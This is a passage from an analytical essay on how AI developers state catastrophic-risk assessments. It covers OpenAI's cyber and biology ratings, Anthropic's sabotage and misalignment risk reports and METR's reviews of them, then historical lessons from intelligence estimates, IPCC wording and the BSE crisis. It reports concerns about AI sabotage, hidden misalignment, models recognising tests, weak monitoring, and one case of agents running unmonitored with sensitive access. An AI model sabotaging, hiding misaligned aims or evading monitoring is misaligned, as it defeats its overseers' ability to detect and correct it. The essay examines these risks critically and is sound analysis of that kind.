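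| February 2025 | Deep research | Medium for cyber | Better results on hacking puzzles, including professional-level ones |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High for biology | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice do severe harm; rated High as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High for cyber | No definitive evidence that it could automate attacks from start to finish; rated High as a precaution |
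| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical for cyber | Found software flaws that nobody had known about |

Cyber risk rose fastest. In January 2025 OpenAI still rated its o3-mini model Low, and Astra reached Critical nineteen months later.

In April 2025 OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels from the scale, so readers could no longer tell from the rating whether a model was far below High or just short of it. GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's hacking challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November, but both counted as below High. OpenAI published the scores, so readers could see the difference if they looked beyond the rating.

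OpenAI usually warned people before it raised a rating. In February 2025 it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and it applied the High rating five months later. In December 2025 it said that its next models might reach High for cyber, and they did two months later. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*), and it confirmed the rating less than four weeks later. Short gaps are natural when a company is already testing the model, but none of the three warnings gave officials six months to prepare.

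Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, explains that a model is rated Critical when it can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself across many well-defended systems. *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI based its August warning that Astra might reach this threshold on internal tests and expert assessments from the preceding days. The company paused some internal work, tightened security and arranged further tests with government agencies and safety groups. The UK AI Security Institute's later results supported the rating.

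In 2023, OpenAI could reassure people that GPT-4 was not very good at hacking. It has confirmed that Astra, which people can now use, does have hacking ability, so in 2026 its reassurance has to rely on safeguards that stop customers from using that ability. Calling both models "safe to release" obscures this difference.

### When Anthropic could no longer rule it out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into numbered levels, modelled on those used for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Every Claude model ran under level 2 until May 22, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3, with stronger security and filters aimed at biological and other weapons. Anthropic had warned three months earlier that its next model might need level 3 safeguards.

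Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, which was giving people with basic technical training significant help with such weapons. It said only that it could not clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. In one of its trials, people who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on a planning exercise as people who had only the internet.

This reverses the burden of proof in most of the older reassurances. The Stanford panel found "no cause for concern" in 2016, when nobody had much evidence either way. Under Anthropic's rule in 2025, and OpenAI's practice from that July, a lack of clear evidence was a reason to add safeguards. This approach can be wasteful if the model turns out to be harmless. It also doesn't establish how likely the danger is, since "we cannot rule it out" fits a 2% chance as well as a 60% one. But it makes a company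 act on its doubts, which reassurances tend to discourage.

In October 2025 Anthropic extended the method to sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) put the risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The claim covered the models Anthropic had deployed as of that summer, Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had already released Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the report appeared on October 28.

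Anthropic published two more such documents in February 2026. One was a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy, then a revised version that Anthropic sent on March 3. The other was a broader risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and all less capable Claude models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

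That criticism concerned the argument that the risk was very low. A poor argument doesn't mean the risk is high, but a reader who can't inspect the model can judge the risk only by the argument. By the time METR's review came out, Anthropic had also announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable than any model the February report covered.

### Low risk, but mainly because of limited abilities

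Anthropic's next report covered its models up to July 15, 2026, including one, "Model 2", that it used only internally. The company raised its assessment of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence might still support "very low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The change was the first increase, but someone who saw only the word "low" could easily have missed that.

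Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had failed to notice. It argued that safeguards would probably limit the damage from lesser problems. It acknowledged that hidden abilities might be stronger than Anthropic believed, that models might recognise tests more often than it realised, and that abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grew. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, although the argument is about whether people can trust Claude.

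In METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which appeared on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

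The reason for the agreement matters because it determines how long the agreement should last. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model with harmful aims, the ability to carry them out, and a failure of the safeguards. If the chances are 10%, 1% and 50%, the overall chance is

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.05%

Suppose that a later model is much more capable and the middle figure rises to 20%. The overall chance rises twentyfold to 1%, although the model is no more likely to have harmful aims and the safeguards are no worse. These numbers are invented, and METR gave none. But if the risk is low mainly because the model's ability is limited, the reassurance weakens each time Anthropic makes its models more capable, whereas a reassurance based mainly on alignment or safeguards could hold for several new models.

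Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were judging Anthropic's account of the evidence without the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR did not change any conclusion during that process. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

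### "By less than a factor of 2"

The August report also covered the danger that AI would speed up AI research faster than people could keep up with the results. Anthropic's threshold was a doubling in the pace of progress, and it wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported to investors that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic adopted, but that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

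METR then got much better access, including a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures. A company moving at 1.97 times its old pace makes two years' worth of progress in a year and six days, and no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish that from a doubling. The public version's "less than a factor of 2" was literally true, but its readers could just as well have imagined 1.2 or 1.5.

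METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. However, METR thought that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold by then, and that the public report understated the acceleration. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

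Part of the disagreement was about causes. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had started the speed-up in 2025, though it believed its models had become a key factor in sustaining it. The cause matters because a company that speeds up by hiring people or buying chips will eventually run short of one or the other, but if better models are causing the speed-up, each improvement may help produce the next.

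Estimates of the speed-up rose quickly that autumn. Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's findings, put it at 1.5 times or more. A card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models gave about 1.7 times, and the figure reached about 1.9 once the data included models Anthropic had not released. Outsiders who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had barely changed. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

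A doubling also implies a bigger change inside the company than it might seem to. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through the arithmetic in a personal capacity, without having seen the redacted evidence. Computing power and better algorithms both contribute to a model's abilities. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms depend in turn on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If those two count equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by

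2² to 3², or 4 to 9 times

Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which brought Cotra's rough guess to 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour counted for two thirds of the result instead of half, the range would be about 3 to 5 times before allowing for harder discoveries. People can also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when using AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

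### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's policy defines two ways to reach the threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is the doubling, if it is plausibly due in substantial part to AI and likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling, so the company can reach the threshold before any measurement confirms it.

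Anthropic's assessment changed over the course of two weeks, in documents for a planned public sale of shares. On October 26, 2026, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, and said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement came eight days after the company used the word "imminently", a far shorter time than most readers of the Stanford panel's sentence would have guessed for the same word.

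A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the research is heading. But someone who read only the card would have been reassured at almost the same time as the company was telling investors it had crossed a line.

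The November 10 statement differs from a reassurance about current models in what it covers and how people can check it. Evaluators can test a finished model, but its rating comes after the research that produced the model. Zinner explains that benchmark results are lagging indicators for the same reason, so waiting for them can delay a safety decision until after the work it should govern. A threshold based on what the company expects gives people time to act before a dangerous model exists. If that forecast is wrong, the company has taken precautions too early, whereas an error in a low-risk rating affects a model people are already using.

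But outsiders can't test a forecast in the same way, and METR had to leave out much of what it had seen, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when, so its statement is as open-ended as "imminent" or "near future", although it points towards danger.

The consequences of crossing the threshold are also modest. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for security threats, pursue more ambitious security research and test alignment systematically. It recommends stricter measures for the industry as a whole but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so members of the public would have had to learn of it from the amended prospectus or from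 someone who had read it.

Cotra had argued four days earlier that the threshold already appeared to have been reached, based on evidence from the past year alone, without forecasts. That doesn't contradict the researchers who leaned the other way about July, because Cotra's evidence ran to October, and much could have changed in those three months if the pace of progress has doubled.

### How much the companies' word is worth

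The companies revise their statements, which is the statements' main strength. Stanford's AI100 panels, by contrast, left a sentence from 2016 unrevised through two later reports. Anthropic changed its wording from "very low" to "low" in six months and from "may imminently meet" to "met" in eight days. OpenAI named the abilities that would count as Critical well before it had a model with them. Someone who followed these ratings from 2023 would have learned at roughly the right time that AI was becoming better at hacking and more relevant to biological weapons.

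The companies have also published facts that make them look bad. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses several disclosures in the August report, including training errors and a case in which agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. No regulator had forced Anthropic to disclose them. Defending the company's record in October 2026, Dario Amodei listed other decisions that had cost it money, including strict biological safeguards and support for a California safety law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that these came at a substantial cost.

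The same article describes the criticism of Anthropic that Amodei was answering. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, had complained, among other things, that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. His argument has some merit, since a rigid rule written in 2023 might fit the models of 2026 badly, but the change weakens the link between the risk rating and what the company does next. A threshold is most informative when crossing it has unwelcome consequences for the company, because the company then has to be fairly sure of its rating.

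Anthropic also changed its thresholds between its February and August reports, updating the definitions for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so readers can't simply compare the two reports. Anthropic announced within months that it had met the new definition for research, which weighs against the suspicion that it moved the threshold to avoid reaching it.

A company selling a model benefits from calling it low-risk, but a frightening rating also benefits the company by advertising how powerful the model is. Anthropic's prospectus was also written for investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it played down the danger "quite a lot" to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Yet the November 2 amendment contained one of the franker admissions in this history, that Anthropic had not noticed an acceleration until afterwards. US securities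 law may help explain this, because a company can be liable for presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already materialised, while a misleading safety report seldom carries as clear a penalty.

Critics have also questioned whether Anthropic's evidence supports its reassurances. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist read the system card for Claude Opus 4 and wondered whether it would have looked any different if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. If not, the card can't count as evidence against deception, however many tests it describes. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Opus 4 was dangerous, but little of that confidence came from the card. In a thread that wunan reposted on the forum LessWrong, a critic similarly argued that Anthropic's tests of automated research could hardly rule out a dramatic acceleration, because models were close to the maximum score.

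Independent reviewers can answer part of this objection, and METR did find faults that Anthropic's readers could not have found. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company for the job. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties could not audit a company's books. However, METR's published conclusions don't appear to favour Anthropic. METR rejected the argument of one report, called part of another far from adequate, and found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

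Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time and decides what METR may publish. Anthropic said it redacted evidence from METR's November assessment because that evidence could help other developers move faster. This is a respectable reason, given that faster progress is the danger under discussion. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

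The reviews also arrive late. METR's November review assessed Anthropic's models as of July, sixteen weeks earlier. Anthropic had since released new models, and at the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of task that the best models could complete would have roughly doubled. The finding that July's models were low-risk is useful for judging how honest and competent Anthropic was in July, but much less useful for deciding what to do in November.

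In a June progress report, METR (2026) suggested assessing a whole company at regular intervals, which it considered much more promising than examining a single model at its public release. Such an assessment can include models used only internally, where any acceleration shows up first. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. That should shorten the delay, but Anthropic would still control the access.

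## How readers and officials take hedged statements

An outside evaluator such as METR can check whether a company's risk rating is sound, but not whether the officials who rely on it will understand it. Most of the reassurances in this history depend on words such as "unlikely", "remote" and "imminent", and readers of official documents have long misunderstood such words.

### What "serious possibility" meant

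In March 1951, American intelligence agencies called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had worked on the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days after it appeared what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his colleagues had understood the odds to be much lower.

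Kent then asked the other members of the board that wrote the phrase what odds they had in mind. One said about 20 to 80, another said 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. They had all accepted the phrase even though they disagreed about how great the danger was. The estimate was the twenty-ninth in its series, and Kent wondered whether the earlier ones had the same problem.

Vague words make it easier for a committee to agree, because each member can sign with a different number in mind. The seventeen experts who signed the 2016 Stanford report could easily have had different numbers in mind for the word "imminent".

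Kent's solution was a scale of five terms, much like the British probability yardstick. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin on either side. In one example, he wrote that Fidel Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane before November 1965, and explained that this meant a 25% chance of an attempt. That sentence includes an event, a probability and an end date. Few of the reassurances about AI have included all three.

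Kent admitted in a footnote that the scale had a flaw. A 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but an analyst who calls it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than intended. The UK government's "unlikely" forecast about automated hacking had this problem in 2023.

Kent wanted analysts to write "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. He hoped this would prompt readers to make contingency plans, but warned that the word would lose this effect if analysts also used it for trivial matters. Loss of control of AI would fit Kent's category well, since the International AI Safety Report found no agreed method for estimating its probability.

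According to Kent, when analysts protested that a question was impossible to answer, officials threatened to ask people who knew far less. So the analysts answered anyway, attached some conditions, and hoped the reader would keep them in mind.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the scale gave language a false precision. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however carefully an analyst conveys it. Kent conceded this but deplored it. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by David Wark, found general agreement on what "probable" meant and much disagreement about other terms. After almost fourteen years of trying, Kent had given up hope of a strict common vocabulary.

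### Testing the climate panel's words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, adopted an official scale for describing likelihood. Its seven terms range from "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1%) to "virtually certain" (above 99%). Psychologists can therefore test whether readers understand each term as the IPCC defines it.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers, 60% of them students, through a newsletter at the University of Illinois. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each, they used a slider to show the probability they thought the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

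The volunteers were in four groups. The first saw only the words, and the second could also open the official scale at any time by clicking a button. The third saw the official range beside the term in every sentence, and the fourth saw a narrower range there. The table combines the first two groups into one and the last two into another.

| Term | Official meaning | Median answer without numbers in the sentence | Median answer with numbers in the sentence |
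|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The last row matters most for reassurances. When the sentence contained no numbers, the typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean a one-in-three chance, the same as "unlikely". Critics of official reassurances usually worry about the opposite mistake, that people hear "very unlikely" and conclude that something won't happen. On this evidence, a careful reader of a statement that calls an AI danger "very unlikely" might well come away more worried than its author intended.

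That result has limitations. Half of the sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" were double negatives, such as one about how unlikely it was that heat waves would not become more frequent. These are hard to follow, although Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. Also, someone can rate a danger as 33% likely on a slider and still do nothing about it.

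The official scale helped readers surprisingly little when they had to look it up. Excluding one term that wasn't on the IPCC's scale, only 13.5% of readers' ranges fell entirely within the official ones, compared with 6.1% among people who never saw the scale. Putting numbers in the sentence worked better, and the share of best guesses outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%. The UK government's 2023 paper on generative AI put its yardstick at the end, which this experiment suggests is not much better than leaving it out.

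Even putting numbers in the sentence did not fully solve the problem. The typical reader who saw "very unlikely" beside a range capped at 10% still put the probability at 17%. Some people apparently trust their own sense of a word more than the definition in front of them.

One test sentence was a reassurance with an end date, describing a large, abrupt change in a major system of ocean currents as very unlikely during the 21st century. The researchers pointed out that readers might disagree about what counts as "large" and "abrupt" as well as about "very unlikely", and recommended defining the event as precisely as possible before giving it a probability. This advice would have helped the House of Lords committee, which gave two different definitions of a catastrophe in 2024.

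The results were similar abroad. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, covered 25 samples of people in 24 countries, tested in 17 languages. Verma, Howgego and Padma put the total at more than 10,000 participants. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, and 40% did when they also saw numbers. People again tended to guess too low for high probabilities and too high for low ones. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and that adding numbers doubled the rate of correct answers for the most extreme terms.

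All of these readers were members of the public judging single sentences. An official usually reads the whole document, knows the subject and can call the author, which should help. The State Department's planners had all three advantages in 1951 and still misread the estimate until their chief happened to ask about it.

### Adding a word about time

The IPCC experiments tested words about likelihood. Words about timing, such as "imminent" or "soon", add a second source of confusion, and they have no official definition against which to check a reader's interpretation. News outlets took the Stanford panel's "imminent" to mean anything from the present to about ten years away. Even a clear time limit can become less precise when people repeat it, as the Lords committee's three-year forecast did in the debate of November 2024.

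Vagueness about probability multiplies with vagueness about timing. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others 50%. Suppose an official says a disaster is unlikely to happen soon. One listener might take this to mean a 5% chance within ten years, which is about 0.5% a year if the risk is constant. Another might take it to mean a 50% chance within one year, a yearly risk almost a hundred times as high.

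### What people make of "no evidence"

Officials often say there is "no evidence" of a danger. Testing Treatments, a website about medical research, explains that researchers who use the phrase generally mean they did not find enough of a particular type of evidence to convince them. Many listeners take it to mean the danger doesn't exist. Specialists make a similar mistake. A study in PNAS found that academic papers routinely treat a statistically non-significant result as proof that an experiment had no effect, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026).

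The inference from "no evidence" to "no danger" is sometimes sound. If someone searches a small room thoroughly and finds no elephant, there is no elephant. Louise Cummings (2015), in *The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health*, says the inference requires that the relevant evidence be essentially complete and that someone has searched all of it.

Cummings, a linguist, tested whether the public recognises these conditions. She gave 879 people aged 18 to 65 eight short passages about health risks, disguised as a reading comprehension exercise. In each passage, somebody announced there was no evidence of a particular danger, and one question checked whether the reader accepted the implied conclusion. Four passages described real cases and four were invented.

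| What the passage described | Real case | Accepted | Invented case | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence, thorough search | Whether the sheep disease scrapie can infect people | 71.4% | New asthma drug | 68.4% |
| Complete evidence, limited search | Genetically modified food | 17.6% | Food additive | 33% |
| Incomplete evidence, thorough search | Swine flu vaccine | 25.3% | Source of food poisoning | 16.6% |
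| Incomplete evidence, limited search | Whether the cattle disease BSE can infect people | 20% | Factory effluent | 10.3% |

Readers mostly accepted the conclusion when both conditions held and mostly rejected it when either failed. In the passage on genetically modified food, plenty of research existed but the scientist offering the reassurance had not studied it, and more than 80% of readers refused to accept the conclusion.

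The public's good performance is hard to reconcile with what happened during the real BSE crisis. The government's announcement in March 1996 that BSE had spread to people caused widespread dismay, and Cummings infers from this that many had taken "no evidence" to mean "no risk". Hindsight probably helped her volunteers with the BSE passage, but it can't explain their scepticism about the invented factory. A more likely reason is that they had a paragraph explaining how new the disease was and how little anyone had been able to observe, while the public in the early 1990s mostly heard only the conclusion.

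### How the Southwood report lost its second half

BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that appeared in British cattle in 1986. The government asked a working party under Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, for advice. In February 1989 the working party judged it "most unlikely" that BSE would have any implications for human health. It also warned that if this judgment was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

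The reassuring half rested mainly on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease in sheep. Cummings describes research from 1987 that combined a 15-year study in France with a review of the world's literature and found no sign that scrapie infected people. This was strong evidence about scrapie, but it applied to BSE only if the two diseases behaved alike, which nobody had yet established.

The absence of human cases was worth very little by itself, because diseases of this type can take decades to produce symptoms. Suppose there was a 10% chance that BSE could infect people, and that even if it could, the chance of a recognisable case within three years was only 1%. After three years without one, the chance that BSE could infect people would be

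(0.10 × 0.99) ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 9.9%

Officials could truthfully report no human cases and still have learned almost nothing about the risk. Suppose that human infection, if it were happening, had a 50% chance of producing a recognisable case by a certain date. If no case had appeared by then, the probability of human infection would have fallen to about 5%. That is a real reduction, but 5% is still worrying for something that millions of people were eating.

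The warning's later history is unusually well documented. The BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, examined how the government had responded up to March 20, 1996. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives (2024), all 16 volumes of the inquiry's report refer to Southwood's working party, and one is named after it.

The inquiry found that ministers and officials repeatedly cited the Southwood report as a scientific finding that the risk to people was remote, while its warning was forgotten. Even without misquoting the report, people gradually came to treat a provisional opinion from early 1989 as established fact because they left out the warning.

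Later advice was often firmer than Southwood's. In May 1990 the government's advisory committee on such diseases held an emergency meeting because a cat had developed one, which gave reason to worry that BSE might cross between species more easily than scrapie. The committee nevertheless described any risk from eating beef as "minute" and saw "no scientific justification" for avoiding it. In January 1994 the chief medical officer, Kenneth Calman, said there was "no evidence whatever" that BSE caused Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), the related human illness. He began by limiting this to "the work done so far", but people are much more likely to forget that qualification than the words "no evidence whatever".

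Once the warning was lost, the reassurance about probability weakened a practical safeguard. In 1989 the government sensibly banned from human food the cattle organs thought most likely to carry infection, in case that reassurance was wrong. The BSE Inquiry found that people applied such measures less rigorously because many of them believed that BSE posed no threat to human life.

A caveat can disappear without anyone wanting to hide it. Suppose a statement passes from a report to a press office, then to a minister and then to a newspaper, and the caveat has an 80% chance of surviving each step. The caveat will then reach the newspaper's readers only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Kent knew of this danger. When his office had to produce tables of highly speculative figures about nuclear weapons, it printed a notice in red across the tables, forbidding anyone to use them without the accompanying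 cautions.

BSE differs from an AI catastrophe in ways that affect the comparison. The disease was already in the food chain in 1989, so people were being careless with an existing exposure, and each month of poor enforcement could cause more infections. Officials also knew which organs to remove. To prevent loss of control of AI, they would be preparing for systems that don't yet exist, with much less idea of which safeguards would work. BSE is also famous because the reassurance failed. Cummings lists similar official statements about mobile phone masts and genetically modified food, neither of which led to a disaster of this kind.

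### The fear of causing alarm

The BSE Inquiry concluded that the government had not lied. Because ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk to people was remote, they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry called the resulting campaign of reassurance a mistake. Whenever the public became concerned, the government repeated that beef was safe and that there was no evidence of transmission to humans.

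This finding is more useful than evidence of a cover-up would have been, because well-meaning experts can make the same mistake. Officials who are sure that a danger is remote will see public anxiety as the more urgent problem, and will think that warning people about the consequences of being wrong might add to that anxiety. In 2009, the AAAI panel advised telling the public how comfortable AI scientists were, out of much the same instinct.

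In October 1995, Calman gave what Cummings calls a rare example of an official reassuring people while keeping the caveat. He said that beef was safe and that there was "currently" no scientific evidence of a link between eating meat and CJD. But he added that because CJD takes so long to develop, it was important to continue watching for cases for some years. Events five months later showed that the reassurance was still too strong, but listeners could at least tell what the evidence could not yet rule out.

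Officials have some reason to think that firm language works better. *Communicating scientific findings with the public* (Hunsberger, Geraci and Vaid, 2026) reports two experiments in which explanations with tentative phrases such as "evidence suggests" corrected people's misconceptions about health, but those with assertive phrases such as "this is proven" corrected them most effectively. This supports speaking firmly about what scientists have established. It would have been poor guidance on BSE in 1990, when firm language would have been just as effective at creating a misconception.

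Badly chosen hedges can also backfire. A University of Essex study of more than 4,000 people in Britain found that some of the IPCC's terms made scientists seem "divided" and their predictions "extreme or implausible", according to *How the UN’s language around climate change risks is ‘eroding’ public trust* (2025). But officials can admit uncertainty without losing the public's trust. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* describes two experiments in Britain that compared a persuasive message with a balanced one, which disclosed uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and found that the balanced message did not undermine trust.

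Reading a short message in an experiment is much less stressful than wondering whether beef you have eaten was infected, so these results can't show that a franker government would have avoided alarm over BSE. But the British government's reassurances only postponed the alarm. In March 1996 people learned that the disease had probably spread to humans, and many felt betrayed because the government had spent years telling them beef was safe.

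## Better rules for stating when a risk may arrive

The Southwood working party warned that the implications would be extremely serious if it had misjudged BSE. Officials may have found this easier to forget because it came without a probability, a date for another look or a sign to watch for. Someone who makes a statement about AI danger can leave less room for such mistakes by including eight things:

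- an event, defined closely enough that people could later agree on whether it happened
- a probability and an end date
- what the authors expect after the end date
- the assumptions behind the estimate
- warning indicators that would show when it no longer holds
- how long preparation would take, compared with the period covered
- how far the authors disagreed with one another
- a date for review and scoring

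Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and regulators already do most of these things in their own fields. None of the AI reassurances in this history included all eight.

### Event, probability and end date

American intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), a rulebook that came out of a failed estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies wrote the estimate in October 2002, using terms of confidence without explaining them, and nobody found the weapons after the invasion. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led Congress to demand, in a 2004 law, that evaluators check how well analysts express uncertainty. The directive followed in 2007. *IC's Struggle to Express* describes a much earlier experiment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages into two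 of its main series of reports in January 1976.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, revised the directive in January 2015, so it was in force when the Stanford panel and the White House published their reports. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) says analysts should address "the likelihood, timing, and nature of the outcome" and should not avoid a difficult judgment just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The Stanford panel's sentence would not have met the standard for likelihood or timing.

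Analysts choose from seven levels of likelihood, each tied to a range of percentages. Other official bodies use the same words for different ranges. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) give the climate panel's ranges in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

| Term | US intelligence | UK government | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 55–80% | about 55–75% | 66–100% |
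| Unlikely | 20–45% | about 25–35% | 0–33% |
| Very (UK: highly) unlikely | 5–20% | about 10–20% | 0–10% |

In October 2016 Holdren and Smith called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. On the US intelligence community's scale, that phrase means a chance of 5–20%, but on the UN climate panel's scale it could mean almost zero. Neither scale applied to their report, so readers could not tell which meaning Holdren and Smith intended.

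All three scales are too coarse for the smallest probabilities, which matter a great deal when the danger is human extinction. The American scale starts at 1%, and the lowest British term covers everything up to about 5%. The climate panel has a term for chances below 1%, but it covers both 0.9% and 0.0001%. Experts should state probabilities this small as numbers, such as "one in a thousand".

### When the number is little more than a guess

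A figure such as 0.1% can give the false impression that it was measured precisely. To avoid this, climate scientists rate their confidence separately from the likelihood. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". American intelligence analysts also separate confidence from likelihood. They are not allowed to state both in the same sentence, because a sentence such as "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread.

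The two rulebooks differ on what to do when the evidence is poor. Mastrandrea and colleagues generally want authors to state the likelihood of an event only if their confidence is high. If scientists understand the underlying processes badly, as is surely the case for an AI catastrophe, authors should give neither a likelihood nor a confidence level. They should instead describe the evidence and agreement, and explain which factors and indicators matter. ODNI, by contrast, wants every judgment that would be useful to the reader.

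ODNI's approach suits decisions about AI better. An official deciding how much to spend on safeguards has to assume some probability, and will make one up if the experts don't supply it. But the climate scientists are right that a number alone would mislead. A reasonable compromise is to give a rough range, such as 0.1–3%, and say in a separate sentence that the evidence is limited and agreement is low. The objection about false precision applies much less to a range than to a single exact figure.

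Critics can also rightly object that nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. Forecasters can build a record on smaller events, such as when a model will pass a hacking test, but someone who predicts those well might still be bad at judging whether AI will kill people.

### What comes after the end date

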